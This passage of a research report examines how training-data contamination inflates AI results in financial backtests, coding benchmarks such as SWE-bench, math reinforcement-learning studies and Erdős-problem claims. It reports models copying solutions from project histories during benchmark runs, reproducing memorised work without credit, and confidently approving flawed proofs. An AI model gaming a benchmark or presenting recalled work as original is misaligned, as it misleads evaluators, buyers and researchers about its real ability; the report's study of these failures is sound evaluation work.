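In a more direct test, researchers trained two small models further on market data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by 22% and 18%. Because the researchers had put the outcomes into the training data themselves, the results show that exposure can improve a backtest while making real forecasts worse. The experiment didn't measure how large the effect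 of ordinary training is.

### Telling the model to forget

Researchers often try to prevent look-ahead bias by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. Despite the instruction, it was right 98.0% of the time for quarters between 2010 and its training cutoff, compared with 97.6% for 1990–2010. For the few quarters after the training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

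The researchers got that result with the instruction in the system message, which developers use for standing instructions. When they repeated it in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. So the instruction's effect depended on where it appeared.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even this lower accuracy is uninformative, because a model that has lost access to an outcome can give the same answer as one that still has access but answers as if it didn't. They prove that the answers alone aren't enough to determine what the model would have forecast if its training had stopped earlier. Gao and colleagues' test avoids this problem only by adding assumptions about how recall affects forecasts.

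### Masking names and dates

Masking replaces names, dates and other identifying details with neutral labels. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the companies. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft correctly every time. Across a wider sample, it identified 66% of large companies and 31% of small ones. From one masked statement about retail orders and design centres, it correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

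Masking works better on short texts. The model named the right company for 7.5% of single masked headlines about the largest tenth of companies. Always guessing the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

Masking details can also remove useful information or, sometimes, a distraction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Glasserman and Lin in which GPT-3.5 produced better backtested returns from masked headlines than from the originals. Its general impressions of the companies seem to have harmed its forecasts more than knowledge of the outcomes helped them. This is a reason to try masking, but it also means a change in returns after masking doesn't measure look-ahead bias alone.

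### Later data and models trained on older text

The cleanest remedy is to test the model only on outcomes from after the cutoff. This is an unseen-material test, like asking a model to solve a research problem with the original paper withheld. But there may be very little data, especially for a new model. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 12 monthly forecasts has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 12) = 0.14, so chance will often move the score by 14 percentage points.

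Developers can instead train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then, which allows decades of backtesting. Ren and colleagues report that one such family, ChronoGPT-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. They conclude that at least 54–62% of the unrestricted models' apparent predictive ability was genuine, since 0.95 is 62% of 1.53 and 54% of 1.76. The true share could be higher, because the unrestricted models may also be better at understanding text.

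Tests with ChronoBERT, another dated model, suggested only a modest bias when predicting next-day returns from news. This is much less alarming than the *Profit Mirage* results, perhaps because the tasks differ. The size of the bias in one kind of forecast is a poor guide to its size in another.

An investor wants to know how well the best current model works, and backtesting a weaker model trained only on older text doesn't establish that. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, point out that training a top-quality model just for backtests would probably cost too much, and that there may not be enough older text to do it.

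They propose adjusting the large model's output with two small models, one trained on material to keep and one on material to forget. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives each candidate a score, and the method changes that score as follows:

new score = large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)

If a company's name scores highly only in the model trained on later news, the adjustment makes the large model less likely to produce that name. In tests with Google's Gemma 3, this greatly reduced recall of company takeovers and had little effect on general knowledge. The adjustment can fail if the small models predict an answer in a different format. As with an instruction to forget, an analyst also can't tell from the answers alone whether all the relevant knowledge is gone.

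Filtering out forecasts that look memorised has been less successful. In March 2026, Roy, Misra and colleagues reported in *MemGuard-Alpha* that a filter improved a portfolio's Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11, but they later withdrew the claim. They had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own, and had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. With these and other errors corrected, no filter improved on the unfiltered portfolio's risk-adjusted performance. Leaving out the weakest of their seven models worked better than any filter.

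For an investor choosing between these remedies, results from after the model's training cutoff deserve the most weight, even if there are few of them. Dated models are useful for studying longer periods, and masking is best used as an easy extra check.

### When does a model's knowledge end?

Testing a model on outcomes after its training cutoff requires knowing that date, and developers' statements are not always reliable. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found two cutoff dates for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI gave April 2023 when it announced the model, but its documentation suggests December 2023. An analyst who trusted the earlier date might treat the months in between as unseen when the model had trained on data from them.

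*HindsightBench* (2026) estimated from models' behaviour on dated economic decisions that their knowledge ended as much as eight months before the date their developers gave. This is probably because people keep writing about events for months afterwards, so training data covers the last few months before a cutoff thinly. An error in this direction does less harm, because the models still haven't seen outcomes after the stated date. Ren and colleagues also report that all six 2026 models in the study showed hindsight when given a date, so the problem isn't limited to older models like GPT-4o.

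Asking a model where its knowledge ends is unreliable, since it may claim knowledge it lacks or deny knowledge it has. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore uses 2,226 dated facts to estimate separately where a model's knowledge ends and where its claims to knowledge end. The distinction also matters for LAP, because Llama may have answered "unknown" for 2024 partly because it identified the date as later than its training data, and may have guessed freely about earlier dates.

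*Fake Date Tests* (2026) presents a check that depends less on the exact cutoff. An analyst describes the state of the economy and asks for a forecast, then repeats the question with the dates moved to after the model's release. If the model uses only the description and general economic principles, the two sets of forecasts should have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the model is responding to the date itself.

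### How a central bank or an investor could be misled

Central banks use inflation forecasts to set interest rates. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2023), researchers asked Google's PaLM to forecast US inflation for 2019–2023. In most years, its errors were smaller overall than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a leading survey of experts. The researchers called these forecasts "in-sample", meaning that the model could have trained on the outcomes. A central bank that missed this might conclude that a cheap language model could replace the survey.

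Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes. They also backtested it from January 2019, and compared its forecasts with estimates of current inflation from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

The model's average squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's in the backtest up to April 2023 and 7.3 times the Cleveland Fed's in the live test. The model got the direction of change wrong in 24% of months in the backtest and 54% in the live test, compared with 18% and 15% for the Cleveland Fed. The model's forecasts for the following year also barely changed from month to month, regardless of how inflation moved.

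Some of this gap probably comes from the model's lack of recent data. It had no internet access, while the Cleveland Fed updates its estimates daily. Adding search results made the forecasts move more but didn't necessarily make them more accurate.

In one backtest, a model was told that it was May 2021 and asked to forecast inflation a year ahead. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the forecasts were exactly 8.6%, close to the actual figure of 8.53%. These forecasts are hard to explain without recall, but an official reading them might think that the model had predicted the surge in inflation.

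Even a modest bias could turn an investor's apparent profit into a loss. Suppose a trade costs 0.17% and the backtest shows a gain of 0.21% before costs, leaving a profit of 0.04%. If the gain without recall is only 0.14%, as Gao and colleagues estimate for a LAP of zero, each trade loses 0.03%. The investor may also borrow more because the backtest makes the strategy look safe, which would increase the loss.

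None of these studies traces an investor's loss or a central bank's mistake to recalled outcomes. The falls in *Profit Mirage* happened in simulations, and the live inflation forecasts were part of an experiment. Such losses may have occurred without being reported or recognized, since trading firms have little reason to publish their failures and a strategy can lose money for many other reasons. To identify recall as the cause, an investigator would need to know which version of the model made the decision and what information it had. Ren and colleagues found that no study of trading agents had recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

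## Software benchmarks whose answers were in the training data

Coding benchmarks often test whether a model can fix a bug that programmers fixed years ago. If the original fix is public, it may have been in the model's training data.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became the standard benchmark of this kind. AI companies routinely quoted their scores when they released a model, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had trained on some of the answers, and many of the tests were faulty.

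### From bug report to test result

Each task starts with a real bug report or feature request from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives the report or request and a copy of the project from before the change was made, and has to write its own change to the code. A program applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests, which the model isn't shown. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the change. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, to show that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model's code must pass every test in both sets.

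The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For the Verified version, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested.

The fix for each bug in the benchmark is in the project's public history and usually in every later version of its code. The release notes may also describe it. A model developer could therefore remove every copy of the benchmark from the training data and still train on the answers.

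### Asking models for the original fix

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its researchers considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the possibility that Django might have added a parameter with this name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

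To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details that GPT-5 had not supplied, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judging model rated how much specific information the questioned model produced. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

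GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for the exact text of a Django task and its fix, giving only the task's ID, django__django-11099. The bug was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, because its rule for valid usernames ended in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text or just before a final line break. Gemini described the bug, replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and gave the correct file name and line numbers. A programmer could work out that fix from a description of the bug, but not from the task's ID.

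The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. Opus reproduced several lines of code and the comment above them, but the original fix had deleted those lines, so they were part of the old code that a model receives during the test anyway. Opus did correctly identify the file and function the fix had changed, which could save some searching.

OpenAI concludes that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. The examples support that, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so the examples can't show how much this raised the scores.

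### Correct solutions that fail the tests

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, the original change to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

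Faulty tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, but the two effects don't cancel out. Some faulty tests require an arbitrary name that a model can't work out through skill alone. A model that remembers the original fix may also remember that name, so recall helps most on these tasks.

The benchmark has about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the total. Suppose that no model could pass them without having seen the fix. A model that solves 90% of the other 418 tasks and has memorized no fixes would pass 376 and score 75%. A weaker model that solves only 80% of those 418, but has memorized enough fixes to pass 70 of the faulty tasks, would pass 404 in total and score 81%, so anyone choosing by score would pick the weaker model.

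Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to Anthropic's 2026 system card for the model (a document that describes a model's tests and risks). It must therefore have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have recalled the details from its training data, or guessed them from the project's usual style. Some of the tasks may also have been more solvable than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

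Anthropic looked for recall by having a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that it was memorized. The Claude model gave weight to signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then dropped every task on which any tested model's solution was rated above 0.7. This removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so most of it remained.

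This is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain most of the improvement between the two models, but weaker evidence about how much it contributed to the 93.9% itself. A model could remember an idea or a function's name and write the rest differently, and comparing the finished code might not reveal that.

### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model's successful attempts, made Alibaba's Qwen models better at math even when the rewards were random. The same procedure did little for Meta's Llama.

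*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen had memorized the questions by giving it the first 60% of each one and checking whether it could write the rest exactly.

| Question set | Questions | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
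| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions, and Llama to 2.4%. On the newly released LiveMathBench, Qwen's figure was only 2%. It is very hard to explain that difference without memorization. (Minerva Math shows that a public benchmark isn't always a memorized one.)

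Random rewards can bring out a memorized answer because of how the training method limits updates. It discourages any update that moves a token's probability more than 20% from its old value. If the probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly balance. If it was 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. The method then discourages large falls but not large rises, so a token that was already likely tends to become more likely.

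Wu and colleagues repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic, which Qwen could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, but random rewards did not reliably improve them. The researchers say this rules out the other explanation, that Qwen was good enough at mathematics to benefit from any training.

That goes a bit too far. Long sums with awkward decimals are quite different from competition problems, and the researchers also gave partial credit for near misses, which the usual training doesn't do. A model can also assign a high probability to an answer because it is good at that kind of problem. Some of Qwen's apparent gain came from the standard chat format, which lowered its starting score, and training partly corrected for that. But the completed questions are enough to show that MATH-500 was a bad benchmark for testing a new training method on Qwen.

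### GPQA questions in other words

A more recent case involves GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written to be hard to answer with a search engine. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe how they accidentally trained their model, Soofi S, on rephrased versions of the questions.

The team wanted to include rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks have separate parts for training and testing, and a program picked out the parts labelled "train". GPQA's publishers released all its questions in a single file, which the hosting website labels "train" by default, so the program took the whole test.

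The developers monitored Soofi S's benchmark scores during this stage of training and saw nothing odd. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers. Over the same period, its scores rose by 18.3 points on a programming benchmark and by 9.0 points on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Outsiders discovered the problem only because the team had published the training data. The developers then withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated their averages without them.

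It isn't clear how many of the 22 extra answers came from the leaked questions. The model was improving at other things, so it might have gained some of them anyway. To find out, the developers would have to repeat the training without the leaked questions or test the model on new questions of similar difficulty.

The usual way to screen training data is to search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that also appear in the test. This works for direct copies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a system for searching enormous text collections, found a GPQA question that someone had quoted in a blog post. But the search can miss paraphrases. The question "A ball is dropped from a height of 20 metres. How long does it take to reach the ground?" could be rewritten as "After how many seconds will a stone land if it falls off a 20-metre tower?" The physics and the answer are the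 same, but the two versions don't share even three consecutive words. A German translation would share almost no text with the original. Searching for shorter runs doesn't solve this, because phrases like "how long does it take" appear in millions of unrelated documents.

Droste and colleagues have added an n-gram search to their process, but it would probably have missed many of these rephrased questions. Their other new safeguard is more useful here. They now check each dataset against a list of the parts they may use for training, based on the dataset's original publication.

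Even if the program had worked as planned, Soofi S would have been trained on questions much like those in its tests. This is common. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that the training data of Olmo 3, another open model, include what are effectively more questions of the kind used in major benchmarks. Training on such questions can raise a benchmark score more than it raises general ability, and a search for copies of the test questions would not detect it.

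Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so some researchers look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, show a model a few examples from a dataset before testing it. The examples usually make the model more confident if the dataset is new to it, but can make it less confident if it trained on that dataset. But further training may hide such signs. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated a Llama model and then gave it more reinforcement learning. As that training went on, the score of one detection method fell from 57.5% to 52.9%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

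### Buying tools, reviewing code and tracking risk

Companies that sell coding tools advertise benchmark scores, and buyers use those scores to compare products. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, argues that anyone who used SWE-bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, to choose a product that year relied on faulty data. Hyrax has a commercial interest too, but the basic point is fair. Products use different models with different training data, so contamination raises their scores by different amounts, and buyers can't reliably compare them.

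A buyer's own code may also be much less familiar to a model than the code in a public benchmark. This is the change in familiar share described by the formula near the start of this report. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models on public projects and on private code bought from start-up companies. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. Recall may account for part of this gap, but the private tasks may simply be harder, which is the paper's explanation.

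An inflated score can also lead a company to review too little of what a model writes. Suppose a company accepts 200 machine-written changes a month and expects 80% of them to be right. Reviewers check half of the changes and catch every fault in that half. The company expects 40 faulty changes, of which 20 get through. If only 60% are right, 80 are faulty and 40 get through. The company might not notice until the faults cause trouble, because it decided how much to check based on the score.

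AI companies also use coding scores in safety decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities and decides what protection a model needs before release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) warns that a faulty benchmark can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use.

An inflated score may lead to unnecessary precautions, which is fairly harmless. The inflation is more serious if a safety case depends on the model being good at something, such as finding dangerous faults in another model's code. Contamination can also obscure progress, because a much more skilled new model may look only slightly better than an older one that scored highly through recall.

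### Newer benchmarks and their weak points

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its designers tried to limit contamination in two ways. They took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, hoping that AI companies would avoid training on them for legal reasons. They also kept the other 1,134 of the 1,865 tasks private, with 276 drawn from start-ups' code and 858 from other open-source projects.

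A licence doesn't stop a company from downloading code, or from training on it if the company thinks that is legal. When OpenAI questioned models about the public tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Anthropic also found some signs of memorization. Deng and colleagues designed the 858 unpublished tasks to resemble the public ones, so a model that did much better on the public tasks would probably owe some of its score to exposure during training.

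Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Copying inflates the score in the same way recall does, although the model reads the answer instead of remembering it.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In one, the description specified a single space at the start of a line, but the tests required two, so a model could pass by remembering the original code but not by following the instructions. Other tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

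OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, comes close to this. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 developers built tasks from open-source projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading covers both whether a change works and whether a maintainer would accept it. Cognition says the benchmark accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

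AI Beat (2026) reports that Cognition kept the tasks private when the first version came out, to prevent contamination. But this keeps outsiders from checking the tasks for faults, which is how people found the problem with Soofi S. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin. Devin's website has promoted a new model by citing its top score on FrontierCode.

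Keeping tasks private doesn't remove every source of exposure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the tasks as real issues from open-source projects, so a model may have trained on the surrounding code and on discussions of the problem. If a maintainer later publishes a fix, newer models may train on that too. Anyone who tests a commercial model also normally has to send the tasks to the developer's computers.

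When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on its main set of tasks, 34.3%, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026). A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. SWE-bench Pro's scores were also low at first.

Another approach is to keep collecting new tasks, which are less likely to be in a model's training data. *SWE-rebench* (2025) does this automatically, and its first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects. However, tests taken automatically from old projects caused many of the faults in both versions of SWE-bench. Having people check every new task takes time, and the tasks get older in the meantime.

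### Could the model have found the fix anyway?

A model that saw a fix in training may also be able to work it out independently. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview devised, built and tested its own solution to a SWE-bench task. It seemed to recall the original fix only at the end, and its final code contained exactly the same helper functions as that fix. A search for copied code would correctly flag this answer as contaminated, even though the model had apparently solved the problem before recalling the fix.

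Anthropic found a clearer example in CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Most of the benchmark's questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. Researchers rewrote 100 of the questions, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the rewritten questions than on the originals. The rewritten questions may have been slightly easier, but recall is still unlikely to explain much of the original scores.

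A model's memory of a project's history can even be useful at work. A programmer who uses Django would benefit from a model that knows which version introduced `edit_only`. But the same knowledge won't help with a company's private code, whose names and past fixes have never been public.

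## Mathematics: old solutions announced as new

A remembered bug fix may fail on a company's private code, but a remembered proof is as correct as an original one. In mathematics, recall can instead hide who solved a problem and whether the model could solve an unsolved one.

Much of the confusion has involved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which range from minor curiosities to central questions in their fields. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,179 of them and marks each as open or solved.

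### Ten problems in October 2025

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought that problem 339 on Bloom's list looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

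Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom objected immediately. He explained, The Decoder reports, that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

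The word "found" caused some of the confusion, because it can mean either inventing a proof or looking one up. "Previously unsolved" was wrong. But the model's answer to Sawhney was not misleading, because it included a reference that would have shown any reader who followed it whose solution it was.

The search itself was useful because older papers often use different terms for the same idea, and some solve an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly through searches like Sawhney's.

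### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to solve the open problems on the list. DeepMind gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini. Aletheia checks its own draft solutions, and it returned 212 that it rated potentially correct. Mathematicians set 12 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

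They found that 137 answers (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, so Aletheia's own approval was unreliable. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one, and sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Only 13 answers (6.5%) solved the intended problem.

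The researchers sorted these 13 into four classes.

| Class | What happened | Problem numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia gave the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Aletheia gave the first known solution to one part | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia produced a solution, and people later found an older one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Aletheia found that a published paper already had the answer | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

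That leaves four modest, apparently new results. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems, and the researchers' experts thought that none of the four results would justify a paper by itself. The most interesting is the solution to problem 1051, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite sum is always irrational. Feng and colleagues know of no earlier human argument that directly inspired Aletheia's solution.

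The team had once counted nine new solutions. Every reduction in that count came from searching the literature and consulting outside experts, not from mathematical errors. Finding out whether anyone had already solved a problem, and whether the answer addressed the right question, took longer than checking the proofs.

One reduction came after publication. Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 matched one he had posted in November 2025 on the page for a different problem. His comment was newer than the model's training cutoff, and the logs showed that Aletheia had not opened the page. The model therefore did not get the construction from him, but its solution was no longer new. (It may still have learned the method elsewhere, since the researchers say that experts know the argument well.)

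### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for cases in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source. This is a form of recalled reasoning. Without the credit, neither the model's user nor the original author knows that the model has reused the author's work.

The researchers read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied the older solutions directly. Logs can show which papers an agent opened or mentioned, but not what the underlying model learned in training.

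They consider problem 1089 a very likely case. The problem is to find how many points are needed, in a space with many dimensions, to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians had solved it in passing in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia's trace mentions the sequel to that paper many times, but never the paper itself. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Aletheia openly took half of its argument from the sequel, and the other half is a short construction that a capable model might well find by itself.

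Problem 397 is easier to follow in detail. Write C(n) for the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to multiply some of these numbers together and get the same result as multiplying a different selection. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because the following equation holds for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

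C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

When k is 3, this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). On the left, C(3) × C(4) is 20 × 70 = 1,400, and on the right, C(2) × C(6) is 6 × 924 = 5,544. The two sides are equal because C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544.

GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later produced the same solution. Then someone noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one from a 2012 test used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter on an olympiad forum had called it "too easy".

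Two AI systems might give the same answer because the olympiad problem was in both systems' training data, or because the problem is easy and this is a natural way to solve it. A researcher could help distinguish these explanations by changing the numbers C(n) so that the old equation fails but a similar one exists. A model that had only memorised the answer would struggle with the altered problem.

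### Why a proof checker can't establish novelty

Anyone with some school algebra can confirm the equation for problem 397. For longer proofs, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs so precisely that a program can check that each step follows from the ones before.

Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 shows why this is useful. Four of the five mathematicians who graded it accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". The five still disagreed after discussing it. In the paper, the researchers used an answer from another run, and one of them, Kevin Barreto, formalized that solution in Lean.

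But Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from its premises. If a model copied a proof from a 1981 paper and translated it correctly into Lean, Lean would accept it just as it would an original proof. Showing that a proof is new requires searching everything people have written, including remarks in papers on other subjects, and even a thorough search can miss something.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement is the one that mathematicians care about. Bloom's site had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had stated the problem wrongly there. Aletheia solved the faulty version correctly, and a Lean proof of it would also have been valid. The researchers learned of the mistake only by asking outside experts.

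This matters more as the number of results grows. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A proof's method can give some evidence of whether a model recalled the proof, even when the theorem turns out to be old. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The literature already contained a solution, but the model's proof was quite different. The model is therefore less likely to have memorised its proof, though it could have memorised the result.

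### First Proof and its unpublished problems

Testing models on problems with unpublished solutions avoids much of this investigation. For the First Proof project, 11 mathematicians chose 10 self-contained parts of proofs they had finished but not yet published, and gave AI systems one week to prove them. The mathematicians already had solutions to compare with, and the models should not have seen them, as in machine-learning tests that withhold the original paper.

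It is hard to make sure a proof is unpublished. Before the pilot round in February 2026, the team tried the problems on language models to check that the answers weren't already in their training data. Even so, a partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem soon turned up in an archived copy of his website. Hairer, a Fields medallist, had overlooked it.

For the second round, in June 2026, the team allowed only publicly available models. The entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and systems from three academic groups. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal would. Some proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges.

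*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system, IMProofBench, solved six or seven of the ten problems. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built it around ChatGPT and let it consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five.

These scores are good evidence of genuine reasoning, because the models had no published proofs to recall. The models relied heavily on older work, but in ways quite different from reproducing an answer. They were good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques for a very long time, and one solved a problem with a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious.

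There were only ten problems, though, so the gap between the two systems might be a single proof. The models also wrote many bad proofs. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, said during the pilot that a model produces a confident solution about 90% of the time, whether or not the solution is right.

### Results that no source could have supplied

The strongest evidence that models do more than retrieve comes from famous problems that people had tried and failed to solve for decades. An obscure Erdős problem may have a forgotten solution because few people ever looked for one, but this is far less likely for a problem that generations of specialists have worked on while following each other's progress.

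In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that rescaling the grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He believed that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

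In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved them wrong by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014 (OpenAI, 2026). This time the company had outside mathematicians check the proof before it announced the result, and Bloom was one of those who wrote about it.

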